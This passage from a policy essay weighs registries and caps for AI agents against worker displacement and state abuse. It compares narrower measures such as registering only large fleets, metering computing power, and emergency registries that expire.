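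The balance depends on where the registry is. A country with independent courts may have a low *q* today, and a large economy could cap many of the agents that displace its workers. In a small country where most agents run abroad, a cap would prevent little displacement, but the registry would still reveal what residents do. Under an authoritarian government, *q* may be high from the start. The critic of *IDs for AI Systems* puts the share of people living in liberal democracies at about 7%, though he notes that such estimates vary. A design that is tolerable in a few countries could therefore do great harm if it became a world standard.

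People within one country also face different risks. A bookkeeper may worry most about displacement, while the publisher who exposed the minister's brother may have more to fear from abuse of the registry. Adding up their expected losses would let a large group's modest gain outweigh the ruin of a few critics. But many people depend on those critics to expose corruption, so counting only the critics' own losses would make *A* too small.

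### Narrower registers

Several measures would cover less than a full registry, and most of them would also reveal much less.

| Measure | Displacement it could limit | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register firms' and governments' agents | Much of it, if large organisations do most of the replacing | How many agents each organisation runs | Staff can use their own agents at work |
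| Register all agents except those for private use | The same, plus freelancers' agents | Freelancers' names and numbers of agents | People can label work as private |
| Register only fleets of more than 1,000 agents | That caused by the largest operators | Totals for relatively few organisations | Firms can split their fleets |
| Meter computing power | Large-scale work in data centres | How much each large customer uses | Cheaper models, home computers and foreign providers |
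| Emergency registry that expires | As much as a full registry, while it lasts | As much as a full registry | Parliament can keep renewing it |

The critic of *IDs for AI Systems* wants strict rules only for business and government agents, much as the state inspects restaurants but not home kitchens. A personal agent would carry a user ID and perhaps its model version, and only a court could order the disclosure of personal data after a crime. This would protect the warehouse worker's union contacts well and keep ministries' agents visible to parliament.

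A rule that exempts agents held by individuals would also exempt a shopkeeper's personal agent that does her accounts. Defining the exemption by use would bring that agent into the registry, but someone would have to find out what she used it for. Defining it by holder is cruder but much less intrusive. Inspectors would still have to audit businesses, because employees could run their employer's agents under their own names.

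Requiring only organisations with large fleets to register best fits the fear of concentrated power. Suppose a country has 30 million agents and 2,000 organisations run 18 million of them. Registering those organisations would cover 60% of the agents without including families who use agents to plan holidays. If a full registry has an *e* of 0.2 and the benefit is proportional to coverage, the narrower one has an *e* of 0.12. With the earlier numbers, extending it to everyone is worthwhile only if doing so adds less than 0.8 percentage points to the chance of abuse. That condition is hard to meet because the extension brings in nearly all the private individuals. The law would have to count companies with the same owner together, or a firm with 5,000 agents could avoid registering by dividing them among six subsidiaries.

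Metering computing power avoids the question of what counts as an agent. Data centres could report how much computing power each large customer buys, and a government could limit or tax those purchases. This wouldn't produce a headcount, because by Li and Bye's estimates the same hardware might run a hundred million agents or several billion, depending on the model. Computing power is a better guide than a headcount to how much work agents do, but it is imperfect because efficient software does more work with the same computing power, and some customers use what they buy to train models.

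Hadfield and colleagues want stricter ID requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. This is sensible for preventing dangerous acts, but it hardly affects displacement, because work such as bookkeeping isn't dangerous. They also suggest that AI companies publish regular reports, perhaps every quarter, on what people use their models for. This would help more with displacement, because the reports could show a sharp rise in automated bookkeeping without a registry, though the companies would choose the reporting categories unless the law set them.

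A government could prepare a fuller registry for an emergency and start it only if displacement passed a published threshold. The law could expire after two years and require the records to be deleted unless parliament renewed it. Expiry dates don't guarantee that powers will end. The US Congress attached them to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, made 14 permanent in 2006, and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The threshold is also hard to choose, because unemployment may rise too late to be a useful warning. A government that wants the registry may also claim an emergency to justify starting it. Bostrom's warning applies as well, because the system would have to exist before anyone switched it on.

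### The case for a full registry and the case for none

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the danger as very serious but identifies no good solution, finding that "all known options seem horrible". Supporters of a full registry can accept that description and argue that permanently losing political influence would be worse. In their view, a partial registry would fail because the work would move to whatever agents it exempted. A million shopkeepers with one agent each can put as many bookkeepers out of work as one firm with a million agents. Supporters also hold that the country cannot wait for proof, since by then the government may have little reason to act. They could add that a registry with anonymous permits, no lookup log and a limit on the state's own agents would protect people from both abuse and displacement. This argument is strongest if widespread small-scale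 use causes most displacement and if the cap actually constrains ministries and large firms.

Opponents can cite evidence that displacement is modest so far, while governments have repeatedly misused registers. A cap would be evaded most where agents work on stored files, as bookkeeping agents do. Taxes and public jobs could help displaced people without anyone counting agents, and reports from AI companies could give warning if displacement got worse. Opponents can also argue that a cap would undermine one of Kulveit and colleagues' own remedies, which is to develop AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with a faster economy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent them politically. Under a cap of one agent per person, a tenant might have only one delegate to deal with a landlord who has a thousand.

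That last objection applies more to a low limit on individuals than to a limit on large fleets, which would restrict the landlord but still let the tenant use several agents. The case against any registry is also weaker for large organisations, which have no private life to protect and already report their staff, profits and taxes. Opponents of registries would have to explain why a government should be allowed to know how many people a bank employs but not how many agents it runs.
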